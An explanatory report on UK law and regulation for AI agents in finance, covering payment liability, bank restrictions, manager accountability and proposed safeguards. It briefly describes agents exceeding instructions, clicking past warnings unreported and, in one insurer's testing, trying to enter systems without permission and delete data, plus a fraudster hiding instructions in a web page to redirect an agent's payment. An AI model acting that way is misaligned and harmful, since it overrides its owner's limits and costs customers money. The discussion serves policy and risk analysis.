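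The outcome is less clear if the customer entered the limit only in the agent's settings. The bank could argue that the payment order arrived in the agreed form and that it had no way to know about the limit. The customer could reply that they never consented to any payment above £500.

A court might look to the law on human agents. A shop owner who lets an employee order stock, but privately limits them to £500, may still have to pay for a £600 order because the supplier could reasonably assume that the employee had permission. But English law doesn't treat software as a person who can act for someone else, so a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies.

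The agent's provider may also have to pay, depending on how the agent connects to the bank. A payment initiation provider is a regulated firm that sends payment orders from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If such a firm runs the agent, it must prove that its part of the payment worked properly. The bank still refunds the customer, but under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* it can then demand immediate compensation from the provider if the provider is liable.

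Payment initiation providers also can't change the amount or payee that the customer gave them. It is clear how this rule applies when the customer has chosen the laptop and the shop, but much less clear when the customer has only given the agent a goal and left it to choose both.

The bank has no such claim under the regulations if an unregulated AI company runs the agent and pays with the customer's card details. It would need either a contract with the company or proof of negligence.

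### A fake shop deceives the agent

Suppose a fraudster sets up a convincing website and the agent pays £600 for a laptop that does not exist. If the customer had chosen the shop and paid by bank transfer, the reimbursement scheme would normally cover the loss. Without an excess, the customer's bank and the fraudster's bank would each pay £300 of the £600 refund. With the full £100 excess, the customer would get back £500.

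The scheme is for consumers deceived by a fraudster, but here the consumer never saw the website. The consumer could reasonably argue that deceiving their agent amounts to deceiving them, since they still lost money to a fraudster. A bank could argue that the scheme does not cover the deception of software.

The scheme also expects customers to take some care, for example by paying attention to a bank's scam warnings. According to the PSR (2026), firms rejected 3% of claims in the year to March 2026 because the customer had not taken enough care over the payment or the claim. An agent might click past a warning without telling its owner, and the scheme's rules don't specify whether this counts as the customer ignoring it.

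The fraudster could also hide instructions in the web page for the agent to send the money to a different account. The customer might then say that the fraudster had taken control of the agent, so the payment was unauthorised. If that is right, the customer's own bank would have to refund the full amount, with no £85,000 cap and no contribution from the other bank. The two banks could therefore disagree about which rules apply even if everyone agrees on what happened.

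Paying by credit card would avoid much of this uncertainty. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card company jointly liable with the seller when goods cost over £100 and up to £30,000. But this requires a direct link between the customer, the card company and the seller, which might not exist if the agent's provider bought the laptop and sold it on. A customer who paid by debit card could ask the bank to reclaim the money through chargeback, which is set by the card network's rules and is not a statutory right.

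### A thief uses the customer's login

If a thief steals a customer's bank login, connects an agent to the account and buys a £600 laptop online, the customer hasn't consented to the payment. The bank must refund the £600, and because the purchase was made online, it can't make the customer bear even £35 of the loss.

The customer is less protected if the thief transfers £600 to another account, because a grossly negligent customer could then lose all of it. Customers must take all reasonable steps to protect their login, so a bank might object if they had given their password to an AI agent that later leaked it. But its case would be weaker if it knew customers were sharing passwords with agents and had done nothing to stop them.

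A thief could instead break into the customer's account with the AI company, where an agent already has permission to spend. The bank would see an order from the usual agent, within the usual limits. The customer still would not have authorised the purchase, but that would be harder to prove.

The customer may also have had no duty to the bank to protect this password. The regulations require customers to protect security credentials that come from their payment firm, and this one came from an AI company. Someone who used the same weak password for everything might therefore have been very careless without breaching the rules the bank would rely on.

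An honest shop could lose both the laptop and the £600. If the law required strong authentication and the shop or its payment firm did not accept it, one or both of them must compensate the customer's bank. Card networks also have their own rules for passing on losses. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that purchases by agents fall by default under the rules for payments made without a physical card, and that these rules leave liability with the merchant.

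### What can a signed record prove?

Payment networks and technology companies are developing ways to record which agent made a purchase and what its owner allowed it to do. Shaping Tomorrow reports that Mastercard and Google are setting private standards for authentication and disputes before regulators act.

In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol that Google published in September 2025, a customer who wants an agent to shop unsupervised signs a mandate with a digital key. The mandate can state what to buy, the highest price and a deadline. When the agent finds something suitable, a separate record lists the goods, the seller and the price. Mastercard's system gives an agent a substitute card number that works only for that agent and within the customer's permissions. Visa's system lets shops check a digital signature to distinguish approved agents from other automated visitors.

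A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the mandate and that nobody has changed it since. This would be most useful for the spending limit. If the mandate caps spending at £500 and the order is for £600, software can reject the order before any money moves. If the payment goes through anyway, the customer has strong evidence that the agent exceeded its authority.

The record helps less in the other cases:

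- When the agent buys the wrong laptop, the mandate can show that the customer asked for Windows, but only if the customer included that detail.
- When a fake shop deceives the agent, the record identifies the account or business that received the money, but a fraudster can also have a valid digital key.
- When a thief takes over the customer's device, the signature may be perfectly valid even though the customer never saw the mandate.

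A signed mandate is better evidence than a payment log, but a court could still find that the customer did not authorise the purchase. Under the current regulations, a bank can't necessarily win a dispute just by showing a record that someone used the customer's means of payment. A digital signature might persuade a court more easily than a password would, but the bank would still have to answer evidence that a thief had the key.

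The records also need to work across companies. If the customer's agent uses Google's format and the shop accepts only Mastercard's, the shop might reject the agent or be unable to read its mandate. Breeden warned in June about "fragmentation and walled gardens" as AI firms and payment systems each develop their own protocols. She also asked how customers can securely consent to several transactions at once, a problem that a record of their consent alone doesn't solve.

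### Which banks restrict outside agents

The committee did not name the banks that had restricted outside agents, but several large US banks announced restrictions in October, soon after Meta launched its personal assistant, Muse. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that unrestricted access would expose customers and the bank to unacceptable risks, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026).

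Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes what each bank has done:

| Bank | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | No outside agents until its own protective tools are ready | The risk of thousands of "rogue agents" |
| Citi | No logins or transactions by outside agents, although some open banking providers can read account data | Protecting accounts and information |
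| Bank of America | Limited access to consumer deposits | Unclear liability, and a belief that a person should approve money leaving an account |

Bank of America's reason for its limits is the closest to the committee's concern. It plans to keep them while it develops a way to establish who is liable for payments that AI has authorised. It is also working with agent providers to ensure that customers can trace money an agent has moved.

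EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some tools had accessed customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) lists unauthorised transactions, security and financial control among the banks' concerns.

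One objection is that the restrictions also protect banks from competition for deposits. According to Albu, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. A bank that keeps out other companies' agents while developing its own AI tools could also gain an advantage in selling loans and investments to its customers.

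The banks may still be right about the risks. US regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, Albu reports, and officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable. Opening accounts to every agent could also move market power from banks to AI companies. The *Mills Review* warned that whoever controls the AI customers use to compare products may influence which products they see.

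It is fairer to judge a restriction by whether it targets unsafe behaviour or every outside company. A bank worried about fraud could require agents to identify themselves and limit each payment to £100. If the bank still refused a competitor's agent that met the conditions it set for its own agent, customer protection would be a less convincing reason for the refusal.

UK banks have less freedom to block competitors. The regulation *Access to payment accounts for payment initiation services* requires them to work with regulated payment initiation providers that have a customer's explicit consent. Banks can't insist on a contract first, and must treat the provider's orders like the customer's own unless they have objective reasons not to. A bank can deny access because of unauthorised or fraudulent activity by a particular provider, but it needs evidence and must report the decision to the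 FCA.

A UK bank therefore probably could not apply JPMorgan's policy to agents run by these regulated firms. It would have more freedom to block an agent that logs in with the customer's password, because payment initiation providers must identify themselves each time they start a payment.

### The Treasury's consultation

The Treasury published its consultation on payment services on 14 July 2026. The government said the legal questions about AI agents' payments needed attention as a priority, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026).

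The HM Treasury document acknowledges that the regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" its use. It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents, but does not propose an answer or say who should bear the loss in any of the four cases.

This is less than some in the industry expected. The payments company GoCardless wrote in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* that the consultation would build a "trust framework" covering legal liability, agents' identities and authentication between machines. The consultation includes questions on some of these subjects, but no such framework.

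The government's proposed right of access for variable recurring payments could still affect agents. These payments let a provider make a series of payments of different sizes under one mandate from the customer. A bank might have to let the provider lodge the mandate with it. If the mandate included the customer's £500 limit, the bank could reject a £600 payment, which would prevent a dispute over a limit that only the agent knew about.

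The consultation closed on 6 October, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026). The government intends to keep the main consumer protections in legislation but move technical requirements into FCA rules, which are quicker to change. It said it would explain after the consultation how it will implement the reforms.

### Who should bear the loss?

One approach places the loss on whoever can prevent the mistake at the lowest cost. Another places it on whoever can best afford it. When a customer's agent pays wrongly, both approaches often place the loss on a company rather than the customer, but not always on the same company.

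| Who could pay | What they can prevent | How easily they could absorb £600 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Vague instructions and careless use of passwords | Often with difficulty |
| Bank | Payments above an agreed limit or to suspicious accounts | Easily |
| Agent provider | Misread instructions and failures to spot fake shops | Easily for a large company, less so for a start-up |
| Merchant | Misleading product pages and orders that do not match a mandate | Depends on its size |

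An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who bears the loss. Suppose customers use an agent to make a million £600 purchases a year, and one in 1,000 goes irreversibly wrong. The total annual loss is £600,000. The agent's provider could halve that loss, saving £300,000, by spending £200,000 a year on better checks.

If customers bear the losses, the provider saves nothing directly by making the improvement, although it may still make it to protect its reputation. If the provider bears them, it has a clear reason to spend the £200,000. Its total cost would then be £500,000, which it could recover by charging 50p more per purchase. Most customers could bear that more easily than a small chance of losing £600.

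Sharing the loss equally between the bank and the provider, as the scam scheme does between two banks, could remove this incentive. The provider would bear £300,000 of the original loss, so halving the mistakes would save it only £150,000, less than the cost of the checks. An equal split makes more sense for scams because the sending bank can warn its customer and the receiving bank can close the fraudster's account. But a bank that never sees the shopping instruction can do little about an agent that misreads it.

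The results of the scam scheme support making firms pay when they can prevent losses. The PSR reports that the scheme has cut losses by an estimated £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The firms with the worst records improved most. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the PSR also found no evidence of significant moral hazard (customers taking less care because they expect a refund).

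Moral hazard could be a bigger problem with agents than with scams. Few people want to be scammed, even if they expect a refund, but a customer who regrets buying a £600 laptop might claim that the agent misread their instructions. A record of the original instruction would help to expose false claims. A small excess would discourage them, but it would also make honest customers pay for mistakes they could not have prevented.

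Munday, a member of the Bank of England's staff, argues in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* that developers must build legally sound systems, while regulators and payment system operators must consider how existing rules apply and where new ones may be needed. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves open who the customer should ask for the £600.

The best model may be the existing rule for payment initiation providers, under which the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the provider if the provider is liable. The customer gets a quick refund without having to work out which company made the mistake, and the company that could have prevented it still has a reason to improve. The rule now applies only to unauthorised payments, so it would also have to cover authorised purchases that an agent gets wrong.

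It would also have to cover AI companies that are not regulated payment firms. The *Mills Review* recommended that the FCA "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between activities that need its authorisation and those that don't. Requiring authorisation for every shopping agent would be expensive for small developers, and some might leave the market. If the AI companies didn't need authorisation, banks might have to refund mistakes without being able to recover the money, which would give them another reason to block agents.

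## Who answers for an agent that a firm runs itself

A bank that runs an AI agent itself chose the agent, connected it to its systems and decided what it could do, so nobody has to work out whose agent it was. That may be why the Financial Policy Committee raised liability only when it discussed customers' agents. But a bank's own agent can also lose other people's money. Someone then has to bear the loss, and one of the bank's managers may have to answer to a regulator.

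Suppose a bank uses an agent to trade corporate bonds for itself and its clients. The agent passed all 3,000 market simulations the bank ran before launch. Six months later, a false report spreads that a large retailer is about to go bankrupt. The agent sells £150 million of the retailer's bonds in ten minutes, and the price recovers once the retailer denies the report. The bank loses £20 million. A pension fund, which had asked the bank to sell its bonds gradually over a week, loses £3 million because the agent sold them all at the lowest prices.

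| Who might act | What they would need to show | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator, against the bank | The bank broke a regulatory rule | A fine, limits on the bank's business, or an order to compensate clients |
| A regulator, against a manager | The bank broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | A fine or a ban |
| The pension fund | The bank broke its contract or was careless | Compensation |
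| A trading partner | The bank broke the terms of a trade, or the trade was invalid | Compensation or cancellation |

A firm can be accountable to a regulator without being liable to a client, and vice versa. The regulators could fine the bank for poor controls even if the agent had made a profit that day. The bank could also owe the pension fund £3 million for breach of contract without having broken any regulatory rule.

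### How the Senior Managers Regime works

After the financial crisis, regulators struggled to act against bank executives who said they hadn't known about a problem, or that a committee had made the decision. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and now covers most financial firms, makes these excuses harder to use by making a named person responsible for each important activity.

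A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management role, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the areas that person runs. After a failure, the regulator can use these statements to find out who was in charge.

The regime has no separate role for AI. DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* explains that the FCA and PRA think the existing roles are enough to make someone accountable for AI. The head of trading would therefore answer for the bond agent, but the executives in charge of technology and risk might also answer for their parts of the failure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager would be unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming those colleagues.

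To act against a manager under what the regime calls the duty of responsibility, the regulator must prove that:

- the bank broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened
- the manager did not take the steps that were reasonable for someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped the requirement before it took effect, so the regulator must prove that they did not. This may be hard with AI agents, because the regulator would have to show what a sensible manager would have done about software that even its developers do not fully understand.

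David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told MPs that individuals are "on the hook" for harm related to AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. The FCA's rules stop a bank from paying a manager's fine, and nobody may insure against one.

The closest precedent involves ordinary software that the British bank TSB moved its customers to in April 2018, after which many had trouble using their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. A sister company had built the system with the help of many other suppliers, and the PRA found that Abarca had not made sure TSB properly checked whether that company was ready. Many firms rely mainly on an AI supplier's assurances about safety, and their managers could face similar criticism if something goes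 wrong.

### Did the head of trading take reasonable steps?

Banks are allowed to lose money on trades, so the £20 million loss does not by itself break a rule. The regulators would look at the bank's controls, and might decide that the bank should have stopped the agent from selling all of a client's bonds at once when the client had asked for gradual sales. They would then have to show what the head of trading should have done.

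Some versions of the case would be easy. If the head of trading had ignored staff warnings that the agent treated false news reports as true, the regulators would probably win. If engineers had hidden failed tests, the head of trading would have a good defence. In the example, however, the head of trading received honest results from 3,000 tests and no warnings.

An agent that fails in one of every 2,000 situations has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If it meets 20 situations a day, it will fail two or three times on average in a year of 250 trading days. Running 10,000 tests would cut its chance of passing them all to less than 1%. A regulator could argue that a reasonable manager would have asked for more tests. The manager could reply that no rule set a number, and that more tests would not have helped if none of them included a false news report.

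It is also unclear how well a manager must understand the agent. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports an objection that it is too burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replies that expecting some understanding is reasonable. The head of trading should know what information the agent acts on, how much it can sell and how staff can stop it, but probably doesn't need to know how the developers trained the model.

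Supplier updates make this harder, because the bank would have to retest each new version and a supplier may release one every few weeks. Older versions may have security flaws, so a manager might have to choose between keeping a tested version with a known flaw and switching to a new one that fixes the flaw but hasn't been tested.

PA Consulting makes the best case that the regime can cope. It points out that senior managers have never had to do everything personally, and that the regime already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. A head of trading with 200 human traders can't watch all their trades either, and what matters is whether the manager chose sensible limits and acted on warnings. The comparison is weaker when an update changes the agent without the manager's knowledge, because human traders don't usually all change their behaviour on the same day.

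The regulators say they judge managers by what was reasonable at the time, not with hindsight. This protects the head of trading if the false report exposed a weakness nobody knew about. But the defence would be weak if the same weakness caused another loss at this bank, or perhaps at any other bank whose managers had read about the first one.

### The Consumer Duty and the model risk principles

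Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The duty does not generally cover trades between a bank and another financial institution, but it would apply if the bond agent managed ordinary savers' investments.

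Firms must also check what outcomes customers get. Suppose an agent invests for 10,000 savers and earns a good average return, but puts 200 people who are about to retire into very risky bonds. The average would hide the problem, so the firm needs to check the results for different groups of customers. It can do this without understanding how the agent works, which makes the duty well suited to AI, but poor outcomes may appear only after customers have lost money.

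A customer can't sue a firm just for breaching the Consumer Duty, because the FCA decided not to create that right. The customer can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

The PRA's model risk principles are more relevant to the trading agent. Under these principles, a bank should list its models and rank them by risk, put a senior manager in charge of the overall model risk framework, and control how staff develop and use the models. People who did not build a model should test it, and the bank should know what to do if the model performs badly. In the example, a separate team would check whether the 3,000 simulations resembled the real market.

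Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told MPs that the PRA wrote the principles to cover any technology but deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The PRA has since discussed with the chief risk officers of some large firms how to apply the principles, including how well a bank should be able to explain a model and how it should monitor one in use.

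The principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They are also supervisory expectations, not rules, so the PRA would have to base a fine on a breach of an underlying rule. But a bank that ignored the principles would find it harder to argue that its controls were adequate.

Banks may also struggle to follow the principles. Validating a model usually relies on understanding its internal workings and how its inputs lead to its outputs. Several firms told the Bank that this does not work for agents, according to Aveni, which sells AI compliance software. If the independent testers can't understand the bond agent in this way, the head of trading can't rely on them to catch every fault. Limits on what the agent can sell then become a more important part of taking reasonable steps.

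### Who can claim compensation?

The pension fund can't sue the agent itself. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, consulted in January 2026 on a draft legal statement about liability for AI harms. The draft started from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so only people or companies can be liable under existing law. The taskforce's statements do not bind judges, although an English court adopted its reasoning on cryptoassets in 2019.

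The pension fund would therefore claim against the bank. If the bank had promised in the contract to sell gradually over a week, the fund would only have to show that the bank broke that promise, however carefully the bank had tested the agent. If the bank had promised only reasonable care, the 3,000 tests would help its defence. Two clients with the same loss could get different results because their contracts were worded differently.

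Other investors probably couldn't claim anything. Suppose an insurer saw the price fall and sold its own bonds to someone else at a loss of £5 million. The insurer would have no contract with the bank, and English negligence law rarely lets people recover a purely financial loss from a stranger. Liability therefore gives the bank little reason to consider the wider losses that worry the Financial Policy Committee.

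### Can the bank undo the trades?

The bank might ask its trading partners to cancel trades that its agent made by mistake. Exchanges have rules for cancelling obvious errors, but otherwise a mistake by one side rarely makes a contract invalid unless the other side knew about it. In a 1939 English case, a seller meant to offer hare skins at a price per skin but offered them at that price per pound, which was about three skins. The court did not let the buyer enforce the deal, because he must have realised that the price was wrong.

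Deciding who knew what is harder when software makes both sides of the deal. Singapore's highest court considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which a company called B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, Quoine changed some login details but failed to update part of its system, and most of the usual offers to buy and sell disappeared.

B2C2's programmer had set its software to use a price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, if there were too few offers to calculate a normal price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough security, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the ether's market value.

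Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought in the mistaken belief that they would pay close to the market price, and that B2C2 must have known this. But nobody at B2C2 had seen the trades before they happened.

The court decided to look at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known or expected that the program would trade at such prices only with someone who was making a mistake. It found that he had not, so the contracts were valid and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

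The programmer's knowledge was a reasonable guide because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing with the same information, and because he had typed in the price of 10 bitcoin himself. With an AI agent, it may not be clear who the programmer is. The supplier trained the model, the bank's engineers connected it to the market, and a trader wrote its instructions. Perhaps none of them thought about the price the agent eventually chose.

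If courts applied the majority's test strictly, they might find that nobody knew about the mistake, and the trade would stand however absurd the price. This could hurt the bank if its agent sold bonds far too cheaply to another firm's agent, or help it if its agent was the buyer. Mance's approach would avoid this result, but traders would be less certain that their deals were final.

An AI agent might also write in its log that the other side had probably made a mistake, and then trade anyway. The Singapore court did not have to decide whether such a log could count as the bank's knowledge. Its decisions do not bind English courts, although English judges may find them persuasive.

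### What can the bank recover from its AI supplier?

After paying the pension fund, the bank in the example has lost £23 million. It may want its AI supplier to pay some of this, especially if an update caused the problem. Under a typical software contract, the bank would first have to show that the supplier had broken a promise. Suppliers usually promise to provide a working service with reasonable care, not to make good trades. Many also state that their models can be wrong and that customers should check the results.

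Even a successful claim may bring in little money. Suppose the bank pays the supplier £2 million a year.

| Contract term | Most the bank could recover |
|---|---|
| The supplier's liability is limited to one year's fees | £2 million |
| It is limited to five years' fees | £10 million |
| The contract excludes trading losses | Nothing |
| The contract has no limit | £23 million |

English courts can sometimes refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for large companies that had lawyers and chose to sign. The law also exempts some international contracts, which may matter because many AI suppliers are American.

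Suppliers have a reasonable argument for these limits. If 50 banks used the same faulty model and each lost £23 million, the total would be £1.15 billion, compared with £100 million in annual fees. The supplier might be unable to pay or to buy enough insurance. Even a bank whose contract had no limit could then recover much less than it was owed, because many other banks would be claiming at the same time.

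Contracts can also divide the work of preventing losses. A UK industry taskforce that includes the authorities has published a "shared responsibility model", which Breeden's letter to MPs describes as an agreed baseline for managing security risks between AI suppliers and financial firms. For example, a supplier might protect the model from tampering while the bank controls which of its own systems the agent can reach. The baseline covers security, so the bank and its supplier would still have to agree who pays for losses from a bad trade.

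A contract can move some of the cost to the supplier, but it can't transfer the bank's accountability. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA holds that responsibility must remain clearly within the Senior Managers Regime even when a firm outsources the system. In October, the FCA warned firms about the risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

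### Does AI need its own rules?

The Treasury Committee made its "wait-and-see" criticism in a report of 20 January 2026, which found that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI, according to the law firm HFW. The MPs' best argument is that this lack of clarity can lead a careful manager to reject a useful AI system for fear of personal liability, and a less careful one to assume that anything the rules do not mention is allowed. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the committee appears to have heard evidence of the first problem.

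The MPs wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, but they did not ask for a new AI law. They also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud companies under direct oversight as "critical third parties". The Treasury had not yet chosen any companies when Breeden replied for the Bank in April.

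Breeden rejected the criticism in that letter. The Bank's best argument was that broad rules can cover technology that didn't exist when regulators wrote them. The model risk principles date from 2023, before most firms had heard of AI agents, but they call for independent testing. When the Bank and FCA consulted on AI in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using it safely. Breeden also said the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified".

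Regulation Tomorrow reported that the FCA's response described its work with firms and its 2024 explanation of how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA says on its page *AI and the FCA* that it does not plan extra regulations for AI, because it wants firms to have the flexibility to adapt as technology changes.

Industry broadly agrees. Linklaters, a law firm, argues that new standards would overlap with the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which already have extensive rules and guidance. A bank might then have to prove the same thing twice in different ways. TheCityUK, which represents financial firms, reports that its members want targeted clarity, particularly when unregulated technology companies are involved. Some would like the FCA to publish non-binding worked examples, while others want more guidance only where there is evidence of a problem. Firms have an obvious interest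 in lighter regulation, though their managers also want to know which failures could end their careers.

By June, Breeden sounded less sure that the existing rules were enough. In her Sintra speech, she said regulators "must keep asking" whether rules that apply to all technology remain sufficient. Seers, reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that AI needs bespoke regulation, which goes further than what she said. Breeden's best argument was that nobody had written the existing rules with autonomous agents in mind. This matters for the reasonable steps test, which depends on what a manager did, because the manager may do very little between approving an agent and hearing about its losses.

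The Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills for the FCA, took a middle position in July. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the overall framework "remains sound". No firm had argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime, although many were considering how to comply as they automated more work. The law firm Freshfields (2026) highlights the review's call for a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of the existing rules.

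Mills's best argument against writing detailed rules now is that rules about today's agents could soon be out of date. Developers had released more than 20 frontier models since the review began in late 2025. But the review also found that accountability becomes harder to trace as people move from approving an agent's actions to observing them, and it recommended that the FCA monitor this change and adapt its framework. Firms' satisfaction with the current regime is only modest evidence that it works, because it is meant to discipline them.

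All sides want to keep the Senior Managers Regime, and they mostly disagree about how precisely regulators should explain it. Under a rule requiring 10,000 tests, the head of trading would have known exactly what to do, but a bank could meet that rule with 10,000 easy tests. Precise rules work better for things that are simple to check, such as how fast an agent sells a client's bonds. Judging whether a test is realistic will probably always require broader principles and people who understand the market.

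### Has the guidance appeared?

Lawyers disagree about how helpful the FCA's guidance is. *AI in financial services* (2026) came out on 19 October, more than two months before the Treasury Committee's deadline. It gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the FCA's supervision and its work with firms that are testing AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The guidance is meant to help firms apply the existing rules and does not add new ones.

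The FCA's findings suggest many firms needed the help. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the regulator found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that it had detected failings at more than 200 companies, and that lawyers expected tougher supervision and enforcement.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said that the October findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Latham & Watkins evidently found them more useful, since it advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

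The FCA followed this with a page specifically about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November, two days before the *Financial Stability Report*. The page sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

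The head of trading in the example therefore can't blame the agent or its supplier. If Rundle is right, though, the manager would still struggle to know in advance whether 3,000 clean tests were enough.

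## Which safeguards exist and which are only proposed

The committee said in November that safeguards should become stronger as agents spread and gain authority. It wanted firms to limit what agents can access, to test and monitor them, and to keep people effectively involved. According to the Bank of England's November record, testing should cover regulators' expectations as well as the firm's own objectives and constraints, but the committee did not say how many tests to run.

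The committee called existing governance and safeguards "an important foundation". Some are binding rules that regulators can fine a firm for breaking. Others are supervisory expectations, which supervisors ask about but can enforce only by pointing to an underlying rule. The rest are voluntary practices, and the authorities are still studying other ideas.

| Safeguard | Status | Where it stands |
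|---|---|---|
| Order limits, testing and kill switches for trading algorithms | Binding rule | In force since 2018 |
| Trading halts on exchanges | Binding rule | In force; exchanges choose the price limits |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | Binding rule | Covers nine companies |
| Reports to regulators on firms' important suppliers | Binding rule | Starts on 18 March 2027 |
| The PRA's model risk principles | Supervisory expectation | In force for some banks |
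| The FCA's examples of good and poor AI practice | Supervisory expectation | Published in October 2026 |
| New expectations on cyber resilience | Proposed supervisory expectation | Consultation opened on 19 November 2026 |
| The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices | Voluntary practice | Final version published in October 2026 |
| A market-wide halt for faulty AI | Idea under study | Breeden raised it in June 2026 |
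| Public aims in agents' objectives | Idea under study | No proposal yet |
| Simulations of markets with AI agents | Idea under study | Experiments under way |

Most of the binding rules deal with one firm or one supplier at a time. Trading halts are the main exception, since they apply to everyone in a market. The other measures that address how many firms' AI agents act together are still only proposals.

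### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 draft practices on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes the practices as a "menu" for financial firms, not an international standard. Large firms and firms that use AI in critical functions may need to do more than small firms with low-risk uses.

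Four of the practices cover the whole organisation. The board and senior managers should decide how much AI risk to accept, make clear who is responsible for what, include AI in the firm's risk management, and keep staff's skills up to date. Six more cover each use of AI: assessing its risks, choosing a suitable model, checking the data, understanding how the system reaches its results, testing and monitoring its performance, and supervising it. The last two cover cyber security and outside suppliers.

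The final version says more about agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers than the draft did, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final version also asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval.

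Under the 12 practices, firms should include AI-related cyber attacks in their exercises, share information about threats, and plan for the loss of a supplier. None of the practices is only about incidents, and a firm would have to work out for itself what staff should do in the first minutes after an agent starts making bad trades.

This table shows how the practices might differ in use at a hypothetical investment firm with one agent that suggests bond trades to staff and another that makes the trades. The figures are invented because the FSB leaves such limits to each firm.

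| Area | Agent that suggests trades | Agent that makes trades |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Approve the firm's general policy on AI | Also decide how much the firm is willing to lose |
| Testing | Check whether suggestions are accurate and suit the client | Also simulate market crashes, false news and missing prices |
| Limits | Can read research but cannot place orders | Can trade only listed bonds, up to £5 million a day |
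| Human approval | An employee approves every trade | The agent must ask once its trades reach £1 million in a day |
| Monitoring | Review a sample of suggestions each month | Send automatic alerts to staff who can stop it at once |
| Incidents | Correct the advice and contact affected clients | Stop the agent, cancel its orders and decide what to do with its bonds |

The approval trigger applies to the day's total, so the agent can't avoid it by splitting a £2 million sale into ten smaller ones. The limits also need to be in software that the agent cannot change, because an instruction is poor protection when people can manipulate the agent. In a case DIGIT describes, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

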